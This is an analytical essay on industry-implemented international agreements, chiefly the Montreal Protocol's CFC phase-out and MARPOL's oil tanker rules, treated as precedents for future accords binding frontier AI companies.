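# Agreements carried out by private firms as precedents for accords binding AI companies

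## How an agreement between states becomes a duty of firms

Some international agreements achieve their goal only if private companies change what they make, sell or report. Governments negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, but chemical companies made the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants and spray propellants, that were damaging it. Rules against oil pollution work only if private tanker operators follow them. Export controls on nuclear equipment, the tobacco control convention and capital rules for banks also depend on companies, as do the safety pacts that reactor operators and chemical manufacturers have made among themselves. All of these are industry-implemented agreements, whoever signed them.

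Any agreement to limit or supervise AI would have to reach frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022, and he suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power rather than between East and West. Yet international texts on AI, like most international law, mostly address governments. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is one example, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that it offers companies no more than "ethical guidance".

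### From treaty to factory

Five links connect an agreement to a company: the agreement itself, a national law or licence, the firm's own decision, measurement, and a penalty. CFC production in the United States is a convenient example because the duty is documented at every step.

The agreement binds states. The Montreal Protocol's clause on CFCs, UNEP's *Article 2A*, mentions no companies. It required "each Party" to limit its yearly production and consumption to 25 per cent of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, with exceptions for the basic needs of developing countries and for uses that the parties agreed were essential. Such a duty can fail before it reaches any firm if a key state never joins, signs without ratifying, or leaves. Eighteen countries and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI by March 2026, but it was still not binding. *Governing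 dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and Russia suspended its part in New START, the US–Russian treaty on nuclear arsenals, in 2023.

National law then converts the state's duty into company quotas. The US regulation, published online as eCFR's *Production and Consumption Controls*, divides the 1986 output of the five main CFCs among four companies: DuPont with 165.6 million kilograms, Allied-Signal with 82.1 million, Elf Atochem with 52.9 million and Laroche with 28.2 million. Each company's quota was the treaty's own percentage of that baseline, which was 25 per cent in 1994 and 1995 and zero from 1996. DuPont's quota for 1994, before any trades, was therefore about 41.4 million kilograms.

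Few agreements become law so cleanly. The law may come late. The parties agreed to the faster timetable in November 1992, and the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the matching rule thirteen months later, according to EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*. The law may also contain exemptions, as the US rule does for CFCs used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Or it may be so general that others, often the industry itself, have to fill in the detail. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to produce concrete obligations, gives companies a substantial part in shaping both, and leaves them considerable discretion over how they comply.

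The company must now decide whether to comply. A CFC maker could cut output, buy allowances from a competitor (EPA made them tradable), close the production line, or cheat. If it cares only about money, it obeys when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If a violation would bring in $1 million and has a one in ten chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $10 million to deter it. Real companies also care about their reputation and their relationship with the regulator, so this calculation is only a starting point. A company can also follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that if a treaty relaxes its limits once some condition is met, organisations with an economic stake in AI will work to meet that condition regardless of its intent. This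 prediction seems plausible, though no such treaty has been written yet.

Measurement creates the chance of detecting violations, and CFC producers measured their own output. Under the rules in the eCFR, each producer had to tell the regulator how it measured daily output in practice, which conversion factors it applied and what losses it counted. The regulated firms thus produced the numbers by which others judged them. Such self-measurement can work if someone checks it. Wasil and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process, as a case where nobody did. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the convention until defectors exposed it. The offender was a state, but a company that reports on itself has the same opportunity to hide violations.

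The last step is to penalize companies that break the rules. Every kilogram of CFC above a US company's quota was a separate violation, so the punishment grew with the offence. According to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), false statements in producers' reports fall under the Clean Air Act's enforcement section and the federal statute on false statements. International bodies can seldom impose comparable penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can report a state to the UN Security Council but cannot impose sanctions itself. Punishment comes mostly from companies' own governments, which may be reluctant to punish firms that pay them taxes.

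### Treaty, standard or pact

The ozone agreement and the tobacco control convention are treaties that national law carries out. The Basel accords and the nuclear export guidelines are standards without the force of law. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting governments, publish these standards, and their members then write them into banking rules and export licences at home. The standards need no ratification, but a government that weakens them also breaks no treaty. For a bank or an exporter the difference is small, because the rule is binding once the regulator has acted.

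A pact among firms may have no regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, describes self-regulation as a scheme in which the participants set the standards, and reputation, contract and bilateral pressure replace government enforcement. It rates three of the mechanisms it examines as blocked under self-regulation because each needs a trusted outside verifier. It acknowledges that a consortium that sets up accredited laboratories or independent auditors falls outside this definition and could do better, so it is useful to ask whether the members of any pact let outsiders take measurements. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 is the closest to self-regulation, although the US president signed it alongside six company heads.

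### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means that conduct matches the rule. Effectiveness is the change the agreement caused, compared with what would have happened without it. A country can have one without the other. The first step in Article 2A only froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level. If a country used 1,000 tonnes in 1986 and 900 tonnes when the freeze began, because its aerosol makers had already changed propellants to cut costs, it complied in full but the freeze had no effect there. If a second country would have kept using 1,000 tonnes without the agreement, but cut its use to 300 in 1994, when its limit was 250, it broke the rule even though the agreement reduced its consumption by 700 tonnes.

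Effectiveness is much harder to establish than compliance, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. A high compliance rate may mean only that the rule required little.

### Concentration, and why it cuts both ways

Whether anyone can watch an industry depends a good deal on how many firms are in it. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent:

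HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. Albert Hirschman used the index's square root in 1945 to study trade patterns, and Orris Herfindahl came to the index independently in a 1950 dissertation on the US steel industry, according to ProMarket (2024). In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of a market give 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Fifty firms with 2 per cent each give 50 × 4 = 200, and a monopoly gives 10,000. US antitrust agencies generally consider markets above 1,800 highly concentrated.

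The CFC baselines give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,490. A market of N equal firms scores 10,000/N, so this is as concentrated as a market with fewer than three equal producers. The figure covers only US production, and a worldwide figure would be lower, since the index always depends heavily on how the market is defined.

Such a market is convenient for a regulator. Four companies held all the US production baselines for the main CFCs, and eleven appear on the list of companies that produced or imported them. The buyers included makers of refrigerators, car air conditioners, insulation and aerosols. The US programme limited the supply of CFCs rather than their use, so the agency could start from the records of a few companies.

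Concentration also makes an industry better at lobbying. In the standard account, from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a member of a group pays for political action that would benefit everyone in it only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year, and a $20 million campaign could stop it. A company with half the market would lose $500 million, so it will fund the whole campaign alone if necessary. One of a thousand equal firms would lose only $1 million, so it waits for the others to pay. Members of the public have even less reason to act. If the rule is worth $3 billion a year to 300 million people, each of them gains $10, which is hardly enough to justify writing to a legislator. Chesterman thinks something like this has already happened with technology companies, writing that corporate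 counsel have left government lawyers "hopelessly outgunned" in antitrust and intellectual property cases.

Olson's argument predicts how hard an industry will lobby, but not whether it will lobby for or against a rule. A concentrated industry that expects to gain from a rule, or to lose little by it, can be the rule's most capable supporter. For example, EPA moved the end of CFC production up from 2000 to the end of 1995 in response to petitions from both environmental and industry groups.

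### Past regimes as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. Binding international agreements on frontier AI have no past cases, so people who think about them draw on other fields. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, identifiable alternatives and economic arrangements that made it attractive to poorer countries. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) looks to clinical trials and civil aviation, but cautions that AI capability changes fast and that people disagree about what a test of it should measure.

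Most of this literature, however, compares states with states and contains little on how companies behaved under earlier agreements. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Six of the eight treaty entries in Finke's survey concern arms control. Wasil and colleagues examine five security agreements and ask whether any nation was suspected of breaking each one. Proposals follow the same pattern. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some work does address companies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could halt their work,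 and some of the studies in Hatz's review deal with the domestic regulation of nuclear operators.

Hatz lists the dominant role of private industry among the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts and warnings and widens the range of options people will discuss, none of which requires the two fields to be much alike. That seems right for those purposes, but a probability estimated from past cases applies to a new case only if the new case resembles them in whatever drove the outcome. Cases about companies are therefore the better place to start when estimating how likely a company is to comply.

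They are still few. Suppose companies had complied in four regimes out of six. The raw frequency would be 67 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent interval around it would run from roughly 30 to 90 per cent, and even that treats the six as independent draws, which they are not. The sample also leans towards success, since a negotiation that collapsed left no regime to study. It makes more sense to ask what the regimes with good compliance had in common than to count them. Five questions help with that:

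1. **Who produces?** The number of firms and their market shares determine how many places a regulator has to watch and how well the industry can organise.
2. **How much do they stand to lose?** A rough measure is the stake ratio, the share of a firm's revenue that comes from the activity under restriction. A company with a ratio of 2 per cent can drop the product; one with a ratio of 95 per cent is fighting for its life.
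3. **Does a substitute exist?** It matters too whether the same firms can make it, and whether they can sell it at a profit.
4. **Who is outside?** Producers in states that have not joined, or firms that have not signed, can pick up the business that others give up. The ozone regime answered with a ban on trade in CFCs with non-members.
5. **Who measures?** The figures may come from the firm, from an auditor whom the firm pays, from a government inspector, or from an instrument that the firm does not control.

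## The Montreal Protocol and the makers of CFCs

CFC makers opposed regulation from 1974 until 1986, then helped end CFC production. The American company DuPont, the largest of them, led the change. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. They argue that DuPont changed sides largely because it expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. This explains much about the treaty, but not why regulation began or why poorer countries also gave up CFCs.

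### From the 1974 hypothesis to the phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the hypothesis, and DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. A company spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people.

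Consumers acted before the research was complete. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and federal agencies then proposed to end nonessential aerosol uses. The loss of the aerosol market cost American producers an estimated 20 per cent of world sales, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, while European rivals such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept supplying spray-can makers. American factories now had too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices did not rise for more than a decade.

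When EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the rules beyond aerosols, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC makers and users. The Alliance soon had little to do, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes, saying that customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were on sale. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign paper, claims that the company dropped the work because it knew that no political pressure was coming. Both explanations can be true, because without a rule there was no market for substitutes.

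In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the industry alliance, concluded that strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont's management agreed to support a cap on production at its existing level, and the company announced this in September 1986, after the alliance had published its own position.

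DuPont wanted a transition away from CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA advocated ten. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted only limits that left room for growth. The treaty that governments signed in Montreal in September 1987 required a cut in CFCs of about half by the end of the century. DuPont preferred the treaty to stricter rules at home, but supported it only after US officials assured the company that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

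DuPont's second change of position took less than three weeks. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter quoted in *Du Pont*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont end almost all CFC production, senior managers accepted within a week, and the company issued its phase-out policy on 24 March.

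### Why a global rule could pay

DuPont's older CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, were the most widely used types, but they had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and large customers obtained substantial discounts. The substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep smaller competitors out. Most buyers could afford the higher price, since the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. But they had no reason to pay it while cheap CFCs remained available, so the market for substitutes depended on government action. A global rule would also bind the European firms, which had kept their aerosol sales when the American firms lost theirs.

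According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so being wrong about substitutes would not have seriously harmed the company. Hoechst, the largest German producer, depended on CFCs even less. They made up about 0.5 per cent of its annual turnover, or roughly DM 200 million out of some DM 40 billion. But earning little from a product does not make a company support regulating it. CFCs were presumably a minor product for DuPont in 1980 too, when it helped to organise opposition to regulation.

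The choice can be written as an inequality. A producer interested only in profit should support a global phase-out if

s × M − K > (1 − p) × C + p × D

On the left side, M is all producers' combined profit from substitutes under a global rule, s is this firm's share of it, and K is what the firm must spend on research and new plants. The right side is the firm's expected profit without a global rule. It earns C from CFCs if its own government does not regulate them, and D if its government imposes strict rules, which happens with probability p. For simplicity, the left side omits whatever the firm still earns from CFCs during the phase-out.

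All the numbers in this example are invented. They are ten-year totals in millions of dollars, without discounting.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute profits of all producers (M) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Firm's share of them (s) | 30% | 10% |
| Research and plant costs (K) | 400 | 250 |
| CFC profit if the home government does nothing (C) | 600 | 400 |
| Profit under strict home rules (D) | 100 | 100 |
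| Probability of strict home rules (p) | 70% | 20% |
| **Expected profit with a global rule** | **500** | **50** |
| **Expected profit without one** | **250** | **340** |

The leader gains from the treaty and the laggard loses. The leader's position depends heavily on p. If it thought strict home rules had only a 5 per cent chance, it would expect 0.95 × 600 + 0.05 × 100 = 575 without a treaty, and would oppose one. It would support a treaty once p passed 20 per cent, even if nothing about the substitutes had changed. This resembles DuPont's record. The early 1980s correspond to a low p, and 1986 to the point when Steed and Fay decided that p was close to one.

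Even if the laggard in the example were certain of strict rules at home, it would oppose the treaty, since it would earn 100 without the treaty and 50 with it. Once the treaty exists, it can either earn 50 from substitutes or leave the business. Atochem behaved much like this, opposing the treaty until the end of the negotiations and declaring its support soon afterwards.

The evidence that DuPont reasoned in this way is mixed. Joseph Glass, who directed its CFC division, spoke of "tremendous market potential" when regulation was about to eliminate 70 per cent of a $3 billion world market. But a DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had understood the commercial consequences since 1986, so there was little left to discuss. That seems plausible, though it remains an inference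 about motive. The evidence is weaker for a popular variant, in which DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents were running out. DuPont officials denied that patents influenced the decision, and the original patents had expired decades earlier, so their expiry cannot explain a change in 1986.

### How companies shaped the later rules

DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. It revived the programme in 1986 and spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, which Falkner describes as the largest research effort of those years. In late 1987 and early 1988 the producers set up two joint programmes, one to test the toxicity of possible substitutes and the other to test their effects on the environment. Thirteen producers took part at the start and seventeen by the mid-1990s. They shared the safety tests, which every producer needed,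 but competed over the products. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a refrigerant for fridges and car air conditioners, before 1993. A year later DuPont promised it for the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI.

HFC-134a is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were the quicker option. They still contain chlorine but do much less damage than CFCs. DuPont and Atochem, by then called Elf Atochem, expanded HCFC production while they developed HFCs. ICI added no new HCFC capacity and tried to persuade its customers and the British government that an early move to HFCs was feasible.

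Governments came to take positions similar to those of their companies. The United States had led the campaign against CFCs in the 1980s, but in the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs, and the United States, with French support, resisted. Internationally, the producers got most of what they wanted. In 1990 the parties agreed only to a voluntary end to HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In 1992 they adopted a formal timetable that still let large buildings use HCFCs in air conditioning until 2030, and in 1995 they settled on 2020, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment.

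DuPont had less success in the United States. It had planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs and warned Congress that the threat of regulation would discourage investment in them. Congress still adopted an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute, in 1990. It also taxed the windfall profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce.

The producers also lost business as customers found alternatives to CFCs and HCFCs. European spray-can makers first expected to switch to HCFC-22, but after a few companies began to advertise "ozone friendly" products, the whole industry moved to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and outside the CFC makers' control. Electronics manufacturers had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113, and the US military, the largest buyer of electronics, required its use. In 1988 AT&T and a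 small chemical company announced a cleaner made from a natural product, and other firms changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54 per cent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business before it had a replacement to sell.

Refrigeration companies, which worked closely with the chemical industry, waited for it to supply substitutes. The sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead. By 1996 these refrigerators had 90 per cent of the German household market, but US safety rules largely kept them out of America. American car makers converted so slowly that the US government asked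 DuPont to make CFCs for a year longer than the company had planned, to spare drivers higher repair bills.

These sectors operated under the same treaty limits, so the limits alone cannot explain their differences. Falkner points to technical barriers, market structure and how close each industry was to its suppliers. The electronics case also gives good reason to distrust an industry's claim that it cannot do without a product. Users made that claim, apparently sincerely, and disproved it themselves within about four years.

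HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down as well. Producers again supported the restriction. Kevin Fay, who had run the CFC alliance in 1986, led its successor in backing the Kigali Amendment, and the American Chemistry Council and the US Chamber of Commerce supported Senate ratification, which came in 2022. The argument about profits from substitutes probably applies here too, because a limit on one generation of refrigerants creates a market for the next. The World Meteorological Organization counts 164 ratifications and expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

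### Did DuPont make it happen?

The timing of DuPont's research suggests that regulation drove it. The company spent heavily on substitutes in the late 1970s, when the United States was restricting aerosols, stopped when the threat of regulation receded, and resumed when the threat returned. Its margins were thin throughout, so thin margins alone cannot explain why it changed its mind. Americans had also forced CFCs out of most spray cans despite DuPont's opposition. If the company had continued to resist in 1986, EPA would probably have restricted other uses too, though perhaps later and with less hope of persuading Europe to do the same.

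Science explains DuPont's decision in March 1988 to phase out CFCs better than profit does. Neither the cost of substitutes nor DuPont's market share can have changed much between Heckert's letter and the announcement, but the Ozone Trends Panel had released its report. The report did not oblige DuPont to act, however, and most of the user industries went on defending the 1987 limits after reading it. DuPont's managers also expected the report to bring stricter rules, and Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, warned his colleagues that other producers would publicly give up CFCs if DuPont did not act.

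Governments had reason to act because the harm included skin cancer in their own populations and the cost of conversion was spread thinly over many products. Olson's argument suggests that a concentrated industry might still have blocked the treaty. Its failure to do so owes more to the division between producers who expected to gain and those who expected to lose. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

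Expert panels probably influenced the pace of the phase-out more than the decision to end production. The major producers had already committed to an eventual phase-out when a technology panel of the UN Environment Programme reported in 1989 that countries could cut the main CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. A second report, in 1991, found that almost all consumption could end between 1995 and 1997, and the next year the parties set the deadline at 1996. Industry experts sat on these panels, which gave companies influence over what governments thought feasible. But the panels' findings did not always suit companies. Makers of methyl chloroform, a solvent, lobbied against controls in 1990 and lost after the panel had found that users could eliminate 90 to 95 per cent of such solvents by 2000.

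Charles Sabel and David Victor's explanation, summarised by the International Science Council (2022), centres on this kind of learning. They argue that the negotiators agreed on rather little at first, and that the treaty worked because companies and local regulators tried out solutions and regular reviews took account of the results. This account fits the history of CFC-113 well but the HCFC dispute less well, because in that dispute the producers' investments delayed a change that some users had already made.

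DuPont's profits are least helpful in explaining why developing countries joined the Protocol. Industrial countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs, but consumption elsewhere was growing fast, and small producers in poorer countries could not compete in the market for substitutes. In 1990 the industrial countries therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of compliance. They also promised access to the new technology but refused to make licensing compulsory, which protected DuPont and its competitors. The fund, longer deadlines and limits on trade with non-members gave developing countries a reason to join that the market for substitutes had not provided.

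Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty. One treaty is not enough to prove that, but comparisons within the case support the more modest claim that DuPont's change of side made stricter limits possible sooner, after science and the threat of domestic rules had made the change worthwhile. Falkner rightly argues that not everyone in the industry won. The producers fought regulation for over ten years, then supported it as the best option left to them. They lost a profitable niche and paid heavily to replace it.

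### What the phase-out achieved

According to the International Science Council, all 142 developing countries had stopped using CFCs by 2010, and the world has phased out 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Compliance has been very high, despite smuggling and a later episode of illegal CFC-11 production. The council also cites models in which the treaty prevents around 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how much CFC companies would have made without a treaty, and American spray-can makers had stopped using CFCs before the treaty existed.

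The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs persist for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. Individual years vary considerably around that trend. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole had an ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, and NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to the weather. A NASA scientist estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

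The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies remain in place. Only the executive summary of the next assessment has been published so far, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date of the full report. In November 2026, US researchers estimated that the Antarctic ozone hole would recover by the 2070s, about ninety years after DuPont first called for limits.

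## Oil tankers: discharge limits and equipment rules

Thousands of oil tankers discharge waste at sea, often far from land, so regulators cannot start from the records of a few companies as they could with CFCs. One international rule limits how much oil captains may release at sea, and another requires owners to install certain equipment. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) compared the two rules in *Regime design matters* and found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule, although owners had strong financial reasons to break both. The comparison is unusually useful because both rules covered the same industry, pollution and countries.

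### Why captains discharged oil

An empty tanker needs ballast, extra weight that keeps it stable. Until the 1950s, captains filled some of the cargo tanks with seawater after a delivery, washed out the others with seawater, and pumped the oily mixture overboard before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 0.4 per cent of the cargo stayed stuck to the tanks, or 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker. Together, these discharges put a million tons or more of oil into the sea each year, about twice as much as accidents did. Scientists disagreed about the lasting harm to marine life, but the oil killed seabirds and washed up on resort beaches.

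Governments agreed on the first convention against oil pollution at sea in 1954. Dempsey (1984), in *Compliance and Enforcement in International Law*, argues that the freedom of the high seas and "flags of convenience" badly weakened it. A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner registers it in a country with which the owner has little connection, usually because the rules there are lighter. In October 1983, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) replaced the 1954 convention among its members. MARPOL contains both rules that Mitchell compared.

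| MARPOL rule | Who can detect a violation | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast or in protected areas | Aircraft and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detects it |
| No more than 60 litres of oil per mile elsewhere | Aircraft and naval patrols | Courts of the flag state |
| No more than 1/15,000 of cargo capacity on any ballast voyage | Inspectors in the port where the ship loads oil | Courts of the detecting state or the flag state |
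| Required equipment on board | Inspectors during construction and in any port | Courts of the detecting state; the port can also detain the ship |

### The discharge limits

On paper, the limit on total discharge was strict. A tanker that carried about 100,000 tons of cargo and had 400 tons of residue could release only 6.7 tons on the return voyage, so it had to keep more than 98 per cent of the residue on board. The limit of 60 litres per mile would not have forced crews to keep most of the oil on its own, because it allowed roughly 50 kilograms a mile, enough to discharge all 400 tons over 8,000 miles.

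Enforcing that limit depended on the ports where tankers loaded. A tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue, so an inspector could easily recognise the offence. But the oil had polluted another country's coast, and the ship had come to collect the exporting country's crude, so the exporter presumably had little reason to delay it.

Countries with polluted beaches had reason to enforce the discharge limits but seldom had the evidence, because a patrol aircraft had to find the slick and connect it to a particular ship. If the discharge happened outside the coastal zone, the case then went to the courts of the flag state, which the shipowner had chosen. When detection is this unlikely, only a very large fine makes dumping unprofitable on average. Captains also faced the same choice on every return trip, so a ship that makes ten such trips a year for twenty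 years gives its captains 200 opportunities to break the rule.

Oil companies helped propose these limits and supported them, partly because equipment rules would cost more. They particularly liked the limit on total discharges because they owned the cargo and wanted independent tanker owners to save oil that would otherwise go overboard. This probably explains an oddity in Mitchell's figures, which show that careful procedures could save $17,000 a voyage. The saving goes to whoever owns the oil, while the crew does the extra work. Unlike DuPont's support for a CFC treaty, the oil companies' support did little to make the rule effective, because the duty fell largely on others and few governments could enforce it.

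### The equipment rule

Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater and are separate from the cargo tanks, so the ballast never touches oil and the crew has no oily water to pump out of them. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of seawater while the ship unloads, and the residue goes ashore with the rest of the cargo. Segregated tanks work whether or not the crew cares about pollution, but someone has to run the washing system properly.

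MARPOL requires large tankers built before 1980 to have one of the two systems. Those built between 1980 and 1982 need segregated tanks, and later ones need both systems. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Over 200 voyages, ignoring interest, the tanks would cost $5.3 million, whereas careful procedures without them would have saved $3.4 million worth of oil. Most shipping states therefore objected. Mitchell explains that they gave in largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

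An owner who wanted to evade this rule had to get a ship without the tanks past several organisations, starting with the shipyard. The next was usually a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships and surveys them. Vincent Power, writing on EU maritime law, traces such societies back to at least the mid-eighteenth century and says their surveys allow insurers to cover ships and cargoes. Governments added their own requirement through MARPOL. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, new ships had to pass a survey and carry an oil pollution prevention certificate from October 1983, and other ships from October 1984.

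Inspectors then checked the ship in port, where a missing tank was as easy to find as it had been in the shipyard. Port authorities could detain the ship until it no longer threatened the marine environment, without waiting for a flag state to prosecute. A detained tanker earns nothing, so detention was a serious penalty even if no court imposed a fine.

Mitchell gives four reasons for the better compliance: violations were easier to see, sanctions were severe and credible, governments could use existing inspections, and the system prevented violations instead of merely deterring them. In another paper from the same year, Mitchell (1994) describes a regulatory structure that "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". Prevention seems especially important because a government that relies on deterrence has to keep catching offenders, but once a shipyard installs the tanks, the ship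 meets the equipment rule for the rest of its life.

Private surveyors were not always reliable. Maritime Reporter (1992), a trade magazine, wrote that people no longer universally trusted classification societies to certify only seaworthy ships. Shipowners pay for these surveys and can take their business elsewhere, which gives a society some reason to be lenient. The magazine also complained that too many inspections duplicated one another. The duplication was a nuisance for owners, but it made a single careless surveyor less dangerous. Surveyors also examined the ships directly, whereas supervisors judge large banks partly by risk figures that the banks calculate themselves.

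### Could something else explain the difference?

Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, which made the residue worth saving. This could explain why companies adopted crude oil washing, but it should also have improved compliance with the discharge limits. It cannot explain why they adopted segregated tanks, which according to Mitchell gave the owner no economic benefit. The price rise therefore makes his finding harder to dismiss.

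Pressure from powerful states is a better rival explanation. In *Intentional Oil Pollution*, Mitchell (1993) himself attributes the stronger regime to a change of leadership from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had far more power to influence others. The U.S. Naval Institute (1976) reported that the United States was already applying parts of the 1973 convention to foreign and domestic tankers in its ports, although the convention still needed ratification by fifteen countries with half of the world's merchant tonnage to take effect.

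American power explains why the equipment rule exists better than it explains why owners obeyed it. The discharge limits and the equipment rule applied to the same countries in the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to their design. The argument is persuasive, but the effects of design and American power are hard to separate completely. The equipment rule worked partly because it let the United States, which wanted enforcement, check a tanker's equipment whenever the ship delivered oil to an American port. The United States could not inspect the same ship's tanks in the Persian Gulf before loading, or watch it cross the Atlantic.

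A rule may also have high compliance because it demanded little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that this is true of most treaties, because governments tend to sign agreements that they expect to keep. More ambitious agreements need stronger punishment. In their illustrative model of a tariff treaty, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut above about 37 per cent.

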